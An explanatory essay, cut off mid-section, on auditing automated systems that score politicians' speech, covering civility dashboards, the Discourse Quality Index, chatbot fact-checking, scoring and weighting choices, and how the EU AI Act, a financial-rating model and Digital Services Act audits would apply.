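# Who should audit automated systems that grade the quality of political speech

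## How automated systems grade political speech

A speech-grading system is software that gives a score, label or verdict on the quality of what politicians or citizens say in public. Some systems count how often a senator insults people, some measure how well a parliamentary committee argues, and some judge whether a single sentence is true. The operator of a system is whoever runs it and publishes its results. Operators are often university laboratories or technology companies, but some are journalists or governments. Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Analyzing political discourse* (2023) describes an early experiment in which iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, used ChatGPT alongside human experts to analyse the pre-election speeches of six party leaders. In March 2026 the Spanish government announced HODIO (La Moncloa, 2026), a tool for measuring violent and degrading speech on social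 media, though it grades platforms rather than politicians.

People scored political speeches by hand before software did. For a 2003 paper, two political scientists went through a five-hour debate in the British House of Commons and marked 56 speeches. For a 2026 paper, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) labelled 2.2 million statements by members of the US Congress. Anyone who doubted the marks in the 2003 paper could check them against the transcript. No one will reread 2.2 million statements, so checking the software requires another method.

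In an audit, someone other than a system's operator examines the system against a stated standard and reports the result. An audit can find that a score is wrong, but whether a politician should accept a score that the auditor finds correct is a question of legitimacy, the grounds people have for accepting a judge's authority even when they dislike the judgement. A party that loses in court usually has such grounds because the law set up the court, the hearing was public, and the party could appeal. A senator whom a university laboratory ranks last for civility may fairly ask what grounds she has for accepting the laboratory's authority. Contestability, the ability of a graded person to learn the reasons for a score, challenge it and have it corrected, provides part of those grounds.

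### Four kinds of system

America's Political Pulse, a free public dashboard from the Polarization Research Lab, classifies the civility of communication by all 535 members of Congress. The lab, a group of academics at Dartmouth, the University of Pennsylvania and Stanford, collects the members' floor speeches, newsletters, press releases and posts on X. Its models sort the text into five categories: personal attacks, constructive debate, policy discussion, accomplishments and bipartisanship. Visitors can look up any member and see what share of that member's communication falls into each category.

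The lab wants citizens to act on its scores. In Polarization Research Lab's *America's Political Pulse Elected Official Data and Dashboard Launch* (2024), its directors invite them to use the data to hold officials responsible "in their giving and at the ballot box". Rovine's *A New Tool Shows Few Elected Officials Spend Their Time Creating Conflict* reports a plan to extend the data to state politicians. Lee Hamilton, who sat in the House for 34 years, wrote approvingly in Indiana University's *Maybe the Vitriol in Congress Isn't as Bad as It Seems* that the tool "names names", and he listed the two members of each party who made personal attacks most often. Politicians who score well also use the results. Senator Jon Ossoff's official website hosts a copy of Polarization Research Lab's *Elected Official Monitoring* (2024), the dashboard page that ranked him first among Democrats for bipartisanship,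 at 25.72%.

Some tools that score political text are not meant to grade its quality. Hasso Plattner Institute's *Welcome to APSI* presents a public tool that estimates where a text stands between left and right, how far it supports liberal democracy, and how populist its rhetoric is. A left–right score describes the text, but a low score for supporting liberal democracy is harder to read as only a description. A politician who got one would probably want the same rights as one with a low civility score.

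Deliberative-quality scores measure how well people argue. The standard instrument is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases it on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it, and that people find out which norms are valid by giving and criticising reasons. The DQI turns this into seven criteria, each with its own scale.

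| Criterion | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker objects to an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: a demand with no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: an appeal to the interest of a group or constituency | 2: an appeal to the common good |
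| Respect toward groups the policy would help | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward the demands of others | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker sticks to a position | 2: the speaker offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

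In the Commons debate, which was about women's issues, the Liberal Democrat David Rendel argued that taxing men and women separately would help abused women to leave home. This scored a 2 for justification because it completely linked one demand to one reason. Labour's Beverly Hughes scored a 3 for giving three reasons to extend family-friendly employment policies to fathers. The scores don't depend on whether the reasons are true or even good, so a speaker who makes two complete arguments from false premises gets the top score. Habermas also asked that speakers be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out because coders can't observe it.

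In *From DQI to C-DQI* (Computational Discourse Quality Index), Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) replaced the human coders with six language models and ran them on 100 committee meetings of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. They also had a language model write new codebooks (the criteria and scales used to score speech) based on academic literature, ten transcripts, or both. The codebooks based only on transcripts include criteria for decorum and the handling of emotion, but none for the level of justification. The material used to write a codebook therefore strongly affects whether a well-argued speech gets credit for its arguments.

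Track-record ratings are still mostly a proposal. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes "reliability tracking", a browser widget that would rate public figures on their past statements and attach health warnings to those with bad records. The widget would compile a database of what a person has said, pick out dated claims and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would then score each claim by checking whether the fact matches primary sources, the prediction came true, or the politician kept the promise in reasonable time. The widget would combine these scores into a separate rating for each type of claim. Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible already, at a cost between cents and hundreds of dollars per person.

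The design addresses the obvious difficulties, some better than others. For a vague claim, the widget would average over the plausible readings. To stop people from making only safe statements or deleting ones that aged badly, it would also track who says interesting things and who deletes statements. For disputed facts, users could choose which sources to trust. This avoids one kind of unfairness but gives up a common score, which is a serious drawback for a tool meant to hold politicians to account.

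Forethought expects the social problems to be harder than the technical ones. Unreliable people will have a strong incentive to call the ratings unreliable, and perhaps to build rival tools, so it considers an auditable method, and perhaps auditable individual assessments, "probably essential". To avoid being sued, it suggests that the operator use a highly transparent method and make clear that it only reports what the method produces. This would probably do little to reassure a politician whose name appears beside a warning.

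The kind of grading most people will have seen is a verdict on a single claim. On X, users who doubt a post tag Grok, the site's chatbot, and ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and the search assistant Perplexity between February and September 2025, and a finding that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Some of the requests were insincere, made to mock whoever wrote the post. Bots also write some of the explanatory notes that appear under posts on X.

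These verdicts change what people believe. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans of varied politics discussed headlines with chatbots. Their trust in false headlines fell and their trust in true ones rose, largely regardless of whether the chatbot shared their politics. They also changed their judgements when the chatbot's check was wrong or inconclusive, so an operator's mistakes can affect what its users believe.

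Testing such verdicts requires an answer key. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used 24,611 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and found that models did well only when given selected fact-checking material. Models have improved since then, but the answer key is still a set of human verdicts, and anyone who distrusts PolitiFact will distrust a test that treats its verdicts as correct.

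### From raw text to a published score

These systems differ, but they follow much the same steps. The operator collects texts, splits them into pieces, applies a codebook, has one or more models score each piece, combines the scores and publishes the result. Each step involves a choice that can change a politician's grade even when the speech being graded stays the same.

These systems start by collecting text, and the mix of sources can change a politician's score. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, the paper behind the 2.2 million statements, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), a team that includes the dashboard's directors, found personal attacks in 1.8% of posts on X and 0.5% of speech segments on the floor of Congress. Suppose two members each match those rates exactly. If one produces 80% of her text on X and 20% on the floor, her overall rate is 1.54%. If the other does the reverse, that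 member's rate is 0.76%. The lab often reports how many members stay under 1%, a count that would include only the second member. Jacob and colleagues note that their method misses attacks in memes and videos and most innuendo, so they treat their totals as a lower bound.

How a system splits the text determines what gets a mark. Jacob and colleagues cut text into pieces of about two sentences, which is long enough to attribute an insult to a speaker but too short to catch sarcasm that depends on what came before. The DQI's unit is the speech, but coders mark only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be decided. They skip clarifying questions and digressions. Shizgal and colleagues used segments of up to 1,500 words. The median turn in their transcripts is ten words long and the average meeting has about 17 speakers, so a segment mixes many voices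 and its mark applies to the group. An operator who wanted to grade individual politicians this way would have to split the text by speaker.

The codebook, which defines the labels, contains most of the political judgments. Jacob and colleagues define a personal attack as a statement that targets a specific person or group and criticises their character, motives or integrity instead of their policies or official actions, whether or not the criticism is true. "Senator X is antidemocratic" counts as an attack, while "Senator X's vote to reject certified election results undermined democratic institutions" does not. A legislator who questions the integrity of a colleague facing criminal charges may therefore get the same label as one who invents a slur. Jacob and colleagues admit the tension and defend the rule on the ground that specific, falsifiable charges make for better debate than verdicts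 on character. That is a reasonable view, but it is a view about how politicians ought to talk, and a politician who thinks voters need to hear the word "corrupt" would object to the codebook rather than the software.

Scoring follows. Jacob and colleagues used a single commercial model, GPT-4o. Shizgal and colleagues averaged six models from different developers, on the theory that each has its own biases and that whatever they agree on is more likely to come from the text. What they were after is reliability, the degree to which different graders, or repeated runs, give the same text the same score. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

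$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the graders and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the graders agree perfectly, 0.5 if they disagree half as much as expected by chance, and 0 if they agree no better than chance. A negative value means that they disagree systematically. On an ordered scale, larger disagreements count for more, so scores of 1 and 4 lower alpha more than scores of 3 and 4. A system can do well on some criteria and badly on others. For example, the six models agreed closely on decorum but poorly on justification.

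Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after, and reliability does not guarantee it. A program that counted the words in each speech would have an alpha of 1 but would be worthless as a measure of reasoning. Making a measure more reliable can also make it less valid. Under the DQI, one positive statement about a group earns the top code for respect, however many negative statements surround it. Steenbergen and colleagues knew that weighing the positive against the negative would be more precise, but they chose the cruder rule because coders had trouble agreeing when they weighed the two.

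Validity is also harder to test. Jacob and colleagues had two political scientists label 500 statements and compared the model's labels with the ones they settled on, but they gave the political scientists the same instructions as the model. A good match therefore shows that the model applies the definition much as trained people do, not that the definition is any good. Shizgal and colleagues compared their scores with those of a separate model, itself tested against human judgements, which rated short exchanges as good or poor deliberation. They instructed this model to look for reasons and respect, which the DQI also measures, so some of the match is built in. They also told it to disregard who was speaking, but whether a model does so needs testing, since a party cue (information about a speaker's party) can change how a grader scores the same words.

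### How the marks become one number

The DQI has no fixed rule for combining its seven codes into one score. Steenbergen and colleagues added up the criteria that rose and fell together in the debate they were studying. In the Commons debate, respect toward the demands of others tended to fall when the other criteria rose, so they left it out of the index. The Conservative Bernard Jenkin answered a Labour demand by asking whether Parliament would now create "man-free zones". The coders cited this remark as a clear case of disrespect for a demand, but that disrespect did not lower his score on the index.

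The C-DQI does have a recipe. Suppose that a text has $n$ segments and the codebook has $m$ criteria, and write $y_{i,j}$ for the mark that a model gives segment $i$ on criterion $j$. The score for one criterion is the average over the segments:

$$S(c_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{i,j}$$

The score that model $M$ gives the whole text $D$ is the average over the criteria:

$$\text{C-DQI}(D, M) = \frac{S(c_1) + S(c_2) + \dots + S(c_m)}{m}$$

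When several models grade the speech, the final score is the average of their scores. All scores run from 1 to 4, and Shizgal and colleagues stretch the DQI's original scales to fit this range.

Two invented politicians, scored on justification and respect, show how weighting can change a ranking. Speaker X argues well but sneers, and her segments average 3.5 for justification and 1.5 for respect. Speaker Y is courteous but a little vague, and averages 2.5 and 3.0. With the C-DQI's equal weights, X gets (3.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.50 and Y gets (2.5 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.75, so Y ranks as the better debater. If the operator instead thinks justification matters more than respect and counts it twice, X gets (3.5 + 3.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.83 and Y gets (2.5 + 2.5 + 3.0) / 3 = 2.67, so X ranks higher.

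| | Justification | Respect | Equal weights | Justification counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker X | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Speaker Y | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The order flips once justification counts for more than one and a half times as much as respect. The transcripts provide no basis for deciding whether it should. Equal weights also reflect a choice, because they depend on which criteria the codebook's writer listed separately. Three of the DQI's seven criteria concern respect, so an equal average gives respect three sevenths of the total. Stretching the scales turns participation's only two codes into 1 and 4, so a single code for interruption moves that criterion from the highest score to the lowest.

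The last step is publication, and published figures can change. At the launch in 2024, the Polarization Research Lab counted 66 members of Congress who had never made a personal attack. Jacob and colleagues, covering the full two-year term, counted 35. The extra months, which included the end of an election campaign, could explain the whole drop, because members who had made no personal attacks by August could still have made one later. A change of model or prompt could also produce a drop like that, and readers can't tell from the two totals alone which explanation is right.

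### What an auditor could examine

| Step | What the auditor would need | A test the auditor could run |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The list of sources, with known gaps | Drop one source at a time and see whose rank changes |
| Split | The rules for cutting text | Cut the same speeches at other lengths and score them again |
| Apply the codebook | The criteria, the exact prompt and past versions of both | Ask people from opposing parties whether they accept the criteria |
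| Score | Model name, version, settings and raw outputs | Repeat the run; have people mark a sample; swap the speaker's party |
| Aggregate | The formula and the weights | Try other reasonable weights and report which ranks flip |
| Publish | The public page and a log of corrections | Dispute a label and see what happens |

Some operators already disclose much of this. Jacob and colleagues publish their exact prompts, record which model versions they used and archive every label. They concede that a commercial model is a black box, which limits how far anyone can audit an individual decision, and that its maker may update it, so the same prompt could give different answers next year. An auditor can measure how such a model behaves without knowing why it labeled a given sentence an attack. Hamilton notes that visitors to the dashboard can flag labels they disagree with. Those flags go to the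 lab's researchers, so the operator reviews complaints about its own system.

Checking that an operator follows its own codebook calls for statistics and access to the data. Judging whether the codebook is fair to politicians calls for some kind of standing, and people disagree about who has it. There are five main answers to the question of who should audit:

1. A public regulator should do it, because scores that can sway elections are a form of power and the law should answer for how people use it.
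2. Professional auditors should do it on commission, much as accountants examine a company's books.
3. Journalists and fact-checkers should oversee their own field through shared codes and peer review, since a government that supervises the people who grade politicians is supervising its own critics.
4. The public should do it from open data, so that anyone who doubts a score can run the numbers again.
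5. Nobody should hold the office at all, because an official judge of the judges would be one more prize for politicians to capture, and open criticism and rival graders can do the work.

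## The view that a public regulator should audit

An auditor without legal powers can examine only what an operator agrees to hand over. If the operator expects a bad result, it can withhold its prompts, delete old outputs or end the contract. The main argument for a public regulator is that it can compel an operator to give it access to the system.

EU lawmakers recently wrote such powers into law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission's AI Office helps to enforce. Under the amended Act, the Office can order an operator to give access to its system, explain it, and keep all the data an investigation may need. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. An operator that refuses risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of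 its average daily income or turnover. Inspectors with these powers could answer questions that outsiders can only guess at. For example, an inspector could have run the Polarization Research Lab's old model and prompt on later speeches to see whether a change of software explained the drop in the lab's count of members who made no personal attacks.

A regulator also has to justify its decisions. Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must send the operator its preliminary findings and let the operator see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents. It must publish its decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. A politician or operator who dislikes the outcome therefore has some reason to accept the regulator's authority, and much less reason to accept a consultant's.

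An auditor whom the operator hires and pays will usually want to be hired again, while a regulator is funded mainly with public money. The AI Office may recover its enforcement costs from operators that break the rules, which gives it a small financial reason to find fault, but it doesn't need to please anyone it inspects.

The case for a public regulator is strong on access and independence from clients. But a regulator can use its powers only over systems that the law covers, and the AI Act covers speech-grading systems unevenly.

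### When a politician's score is high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those with a use listed in Annex III. These systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Point 8(b) of the annex, as reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of the Act, covers systems intended "for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. It excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

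Voters see a published score directly, so the dispute will be about intention. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts a system only if its provider means it to affect how or whether people vote. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, which for a speech-grading system is usually the operator. The classification depends partly on how the provider advertises the system, and not on whether it changes any votes.

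Two of the Commission's examples resemble speech grading, but only one is classified as high-risk. An AI voter advice application, which asks people for their views and shows them the closest party, is high-risk because its recommendations can steer them. Software that tracks the bills and amendments elected officials submit is not, because it mainly provides information. A civility score has something in common with both, since it reports what a politician did in public but also gives voters a judgment that some politicians behave better than others.

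The outcome would probably depend on how the operator describes its system. A European laboratory that invited citizens to use its scores when voting, as the Polarization Research Lab did in the United States, would struggle to deny that it meant to influence votes. Deleting the invitation would give it a much better defence, although voters would see the same ranking. The European Commission also expects the provider to have developed the system for use in the context of an election, so the case against a dashboard that runs all year is weaker than the case against one that appears six weeks before polling day.

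The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of groups that support democracy, had earlier warned that the test of intention would exclude almost every system. Its *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the draft as broader than expected but asks for changes. It asks the Commission, for example, to cover software that analyses voter data whenever the results feed directly into messages to voters. EPD lists the monitoring of elected officials among the uses that people are not directly exposed to, whereas the Commission's draft excludes monitoring because its purpose is to inform. Only the Commission's reason could apply to a public dashboard, since a dashboard is meant to show people the results.

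Chatbots that check claims are harder to classify. Under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot falls outside point 8(b) if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about elections. When Grok tells a user that a candidate's claim is false, it isn't recommending a vote, but its answer differs from the Commission's examples of neutral facts, which include voting procedures and links to candidates' websites. EPD wants the Commission to state which safeguards would be enough. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that even the final guidelines will not bind anyone until the Court of Justice affirms them.

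### Why the exemption rarely helps

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. Grading a politician does not easily fit any of these descriptions. The European Commission writes in its draft that scoring or ranking data is more than a narrow procedural task, and that a specific evaluation is more than preparation.

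However, it would exempt a tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written. A party could therefore run a civility model on its own leaflets without taking on the high-risk duties. It could not claim that exemption if it used the same model to score its opponents and published the results before an election.

Most scores can't use the exemption anyway, because they involve profiling. A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, and the Commission's examples include evaluating reliability and behaviour. A senator's civility rate evaluates her behaviour, and a track-record rating evaluates her reliability. Data about her public speech are still personal data because she is identifiable.

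It is less clear whether other scores count as profiling. Shizgal and colleagues score discussions in Knesset committees, and a verdict on one sentence applies to a claim. But an operator that combines the verdicts on a politician's claims to rate her honesty is profiling her.

The rules on documentation and registration have a gap. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but one that decides its system was never meant to influence votes needs no exemption and so doesn't have to register. The authorities must find such a system before they can challenge its classification and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties.

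### Who checks the system

An operator that accepts that its system is high-risk has to show that it meets the requirements before putting it into service, and for election systems the operator does this check itself. Under *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an independent organisation that certifies products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The operator verifies its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. This may be useful discipline, but it isn't an audit, because nobody outside the operator has checked the system or its documentation.

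A national market surveillance authority can conduct an outside examination later. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires each member state to assign oversight of election systems to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions. Those conditions come from an EU directive on police data and include complete independence, freedom from instructions and terms of at least four years. Data protection authorities are a sensible choice in one respect, since they already deal with profiling, but they have no special knowledge of what makes a good parliamentary speech.

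The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, recommended them for the job, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). Countries have filled the general role differently. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) reports that Luxembourg made its data protection commission the default authority, while the Italian government proposed its National Cybersecurity Agency. That agency would have to meet the independence conditions before it could supervise election systems.

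In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. They also gave it sole charge of systems inside very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Grok on X would go to the AI Office if its answers about politicians were high-risk, and the Office would start from the audits that platforms commission under the Digital Services Act. A grader that a newspaper builds on an unrelated company's model would stay with the newspaper's national authority.

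That newspaper might have trouble documenting its own system. Under the amended Article 25, a supplier that clearly rules out high-risk uses need not give documentation to a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises that providers of multi-purpose systems must exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts to avoid the high-risk duties. Article 25 also requires a high-risk provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, but it is unclear how much that would help a newspaper whose contract forbids the high-risk use. A regulator that compelled the newspaper to open its files might still learn little about the model.

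The high-risk duties do not apply to election systems until 2 December 2027, and systems already in service by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. An operator could launch in November 2027 and leave its system unchanged, but few would want to keep a language model for years when better ones appear every few months. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, since it could alter every score. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether they change or not.

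Regulators also lack an agreed standard to audit against. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, lists one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and the other standards are still in development. Even with a finished standard on accuracy, the regulator would still have to work out what makes a civility score accurate.

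### Whether the ban on social scoring applies

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act bans some systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if its score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to where the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendments do not change it.

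A two-year record of a politician's insults probably counts as an evaluation of a person's social behaviour over time. The treatment that follows is usually what keeps a speech-grading system legal. A voter who rejects a candidate for insulting colleagues in parliament is reacting to political conduct in a political context, and losing votes is a normal risk of standing for election.

A bank that used the same score to set the candidate's mortgage rate would be in a very different position, as would a ministry that used it to decide which constituencies got money for roads. The Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that the ban can apply when one organisation makes the score and another acts on it, so an operator has reason to care who uses its data. The case of a platform that limited the reach of low-scoring politicians would be less clear. The context is related,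 but halving a politician's audience because 1.5% of her statements were personal attacks looks disproportionate.

### Four operators under the same law

What an operator has to do depends more on its stated purpose than on the kind of organisation it is.

| Operator | Probably outside point 8(b) | Probably inside point 8(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Publishes a civility ranking as reporting | Offers an AI tool that matches readers with candidates |
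| University laboratory | Scores speeches for research | Publishes the scores before an election and urges people to vote by them |
| Campaign group | Uses scores privately to plan its work | Publishes scores to win votes for its side |
| Government ministry | Publishes scores as civic information | Publishes scores to influence an election |

The European Commission expects media outlets to fall outside these rules in many cases, with exceptions such as outlets that a party runs or that offer voting advice. A newspaper could therefore rank party leaders on its front page the day before an election and have no obligations under these rules, provided it was reporting and not campaigning. The Commission also expects to exclude academic research on electoral behaviour, and Article 2(6) excludes systems used only for scientific research. A public dashboard that advises people how to vote would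 be unlikely to qualify for either research exclusion.

The campaign group would find it hardest to argue that its system is not high-risk. The Commission names advocacy groups among the likely users of high-risk election systems, and a group that publishes scores to defeat a candidate will usually state that aim. It would have to document its system, provide for human oversight and check its own compliance, and the data protection authority could then investigate. Its score might reach a few thousand people, compared with the millions reached by the newspaper's.

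A ministry that grades opposition politicians is the most troubling case. It would almost certainly call the grades public information, and the test of intention gives it an incentive to do so. The authority could reject that label, but it would have to prove what the government intended. If the system was high-risk and already in service by December 2027, the ministry might have until August 2030 to comply. The Spanish government's HODIO is not such a case at present, because it grades platforms rather than politicians. A politician graded by a ministry might still have personal rights under data protection law or Article 86 of the AI Act, but those are separate from a regulator's duty to audit.

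This is a poor way to control influence over voters because it burdens operators who admit their aims and largely spares those who keep quiet about them. A rule based on reach would be better, perhaps covering any score given to a named politician that a large audience sees during a campaign. EU law already uses audience size to decide which platforms have extra duties. But such a rule would also put many more of the government's critics under a public regulator.

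### A state that judges its critics

People who grade politicians are often criticising the government, and regulators depend on governments in some ways even when their independence is guaranteed. Under the directive behind Article 74(8), a government may itself appoint the members of the supervisory authority if the procedure is transparent. It cannot then tell them what to decide, but it can choose people who are likely to agree with it. The AI Office is even closer to politics because it belongs to the Commission, whose members are politicians, and Grok's users can ask it whether those politicians are telling the truth.

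A regulator could do a lot of damage without finding a breach. For example, a campaign group with three staff might rank the prime minister last for honesty. Two months before the election, the regulator asks for its prompts, logs, test results and correspondence with its model supplier. The request may be lawful and even well founded, but answering it could take up most of the campaign, and other groups might be deterred from publishing rankings. The worry is realistic, as US officials have already taken action against NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

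Courts can stop abuse, as supporters usually reply, and this is a real advantage over leaving the matter to ministers. But a judgment in the group's favour a year after the election would come too late to help its campaign. The objection is serious because the regulator can seal rooms and impose daily penalties, the same powers that seemed so useful against a secretive operator.

### Supervising the rater but not the rating

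Financial law offers a possible model for overseeing graders without controlling their grades. Credit rating agencies grade companies and governments on how likely they are to repay their debts, and those graded often resent the result. The EU has regulated the agencies since 2009, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised them since 2011. ESMA can inspect an agency's records, police its conflicts of interest and fine it. But EU law forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods behind them.

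In 2019, for example, ESMA fined Fitch about €5.1 million over a shareholder who also sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated. To find a breach, ESMA had to establish who owned what and which safeguards Fitch had failed to apply, but not whether any of the ratings were too generous. Rating agencies must also publish their methods and, before they publish a rating, give the rated organisation a full working day to point out factual errors.

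The EU has since extended the approach to ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Those rules have applied since July 2026 and include the same ban on interfering with content. ESG ratings are a better comparison for speech grading because they too put numbers on contested values, and different raters often disagree about the same company. Lawmakers made raters disclose their methods and keep rating separate from businesses such as consulting, without deciding which ratings were correct.

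A regulator of speech-grading systems could work in much the same way. It could ask who pays the operator and whether its staff also work for a party. It could check that the operator announced changes to its codebook and corrected misattributed quotations. If an operator had scored one party's speeches with an old model and another party's with a new one, the regulator could find fault without holding any view about civility. It could not object to the operator counting "Senator X is antidemocratic" as a personal attack.

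That would catch a good deal of carelessness and some dishonesty. The trouble starts when the regulator asks whether the scores are any good.

Credit rating agencies have to test their methods against experience, and they can because borrowers either default or don't. If an agency's method implies that 2% of the borrowers in some grade will default within five years, that means 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers. If 100 default, the method has probably failed, and people with quite different theories of credit can agree on that. No comparable event shows whether a speech's civility score was right. To test the score, someone has to choose the people whose judgement counts as correct, and a regulator that made the choice would be deciding what civility is.

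The regulator could avoid this by checking only whether an operator's software applies the operator's own codebook as trained people would, but a partisan codebook can easily pass that test. An operator could define any call for lower taxes as disrespect toward the poor, train its coders to agree, and show the regulator that the software's ratings closely match theirs. Track-record ratings are a partial exception because some predictions plainly come true or fail, but vague claims and broken promises still require judgement.

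Rules about procedure can also affect content. During the euro crisis, governments complained about rating agencies that downgraded their debt. In 2013 EU lawmakers required agencies to set a calendar for ratings of governments, with no more than three dates a year for ratings the government hadn't asked for, and to publish on Fridays after the markets closed. These limits are reasonable in finance, where a surprise downgrade can cause a panic. A similar rule for political speech could keep scores from voters during the last month of a campaign without changing any of the grading criteria. A ban on interference would therefore have to protect operators' control over the timing of publication as well as the content.

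There is also less reason to supervise speech graders than credit rating agencies. Banking rules gave credit ratings an official use, and many agencies take fees from the companies they rate. Most civility scores have no official use, and the politicians being graded don't pay for them. The scores are opinions about powerful people, and a democracy should be slow to regulate such opinions. The case for supervision would be much stronger if a government based decisions on the scores or if politicians paid for them.

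A regulator following the financial model can audit conflicts of interest, disclosure, record-keeping and whether an operator follows its own rules, but not whether the scores are valid, because there is no neutral event to test them against. The AI Act has no clause that stops a supervisor from interfering with the content of a political score. If lawmakers want a public regulator for speech-grading systems, they should add such a clause before they widen the Act to cover more of them. A politician who thinks the codebook itself is unfair would then have to take that argument to the operator and the voters.

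## The view that commissioned professional auditors should do it

Large companies pay outside accounting firms to audit them every year. The firm compares the company's books with published accounting standards and signs an opinion for shareholders and lenders. The company accepts this because it wants their money, and they wouldn't trust figures that no outsider had checked. Supporters of commissioned audits want the operators of speech-grading systems to hire a professional firm in the same way, give it access to their prompts and archived labels, and publish what it reports.

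A private auditor avoids some of the dangers of a public regulator. It can't seal a campaign group's office two months before an election, and the prime minister doesn't choose its partners. A firm that audited a dozen operators would also learn which faults are common. And a published standard lets outsiders check the auditor. If the standard requires the auditor to swap the party names in a sample of speeches and score them again, anyone can check the audit report to see whether it did.

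The EU has been trying out commissioned audits on the largest online platforms since 2023, and that experience offers evidence on whether auditors' wish to be hired again compromises their work.

### How the Digital Services Act audits work

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in the DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*). These services must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify.

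The platform writes this assessment itself, so Article 37 adds an outside check. At least once a year, the platform must pay for an independent audit and give the auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

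A supplementary regulation from 2024 requires auditors to rate the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and to state the criteria they used. A single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. If any rating is less than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential material.

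Article 40 lets researchers study the same platforms without being paid by them. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data for work on systemic risks, and a wider group can request data that is already public on the platform. The detailed rules on internal data took effect only in October 2025, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that platforms had received no requests during the period it covers. For public data, Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes barriers that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. If access improves, a researcher could test Grok directly by collecting its verdicts on politicians from rival parties, which an auditor reading X's risk assessment might never do.

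### Which speech-grading systems the Act covers

The AI Act's rules depend mainly on what a system is for, while these DSA duties depend on the size of the service that uses it. A platform has to consider how its recommender system, content moderation and any other relevant algorithms affect the listed risks. The audit therefore covers a speech-grading system when a very large platform or search engine builds it into its service.

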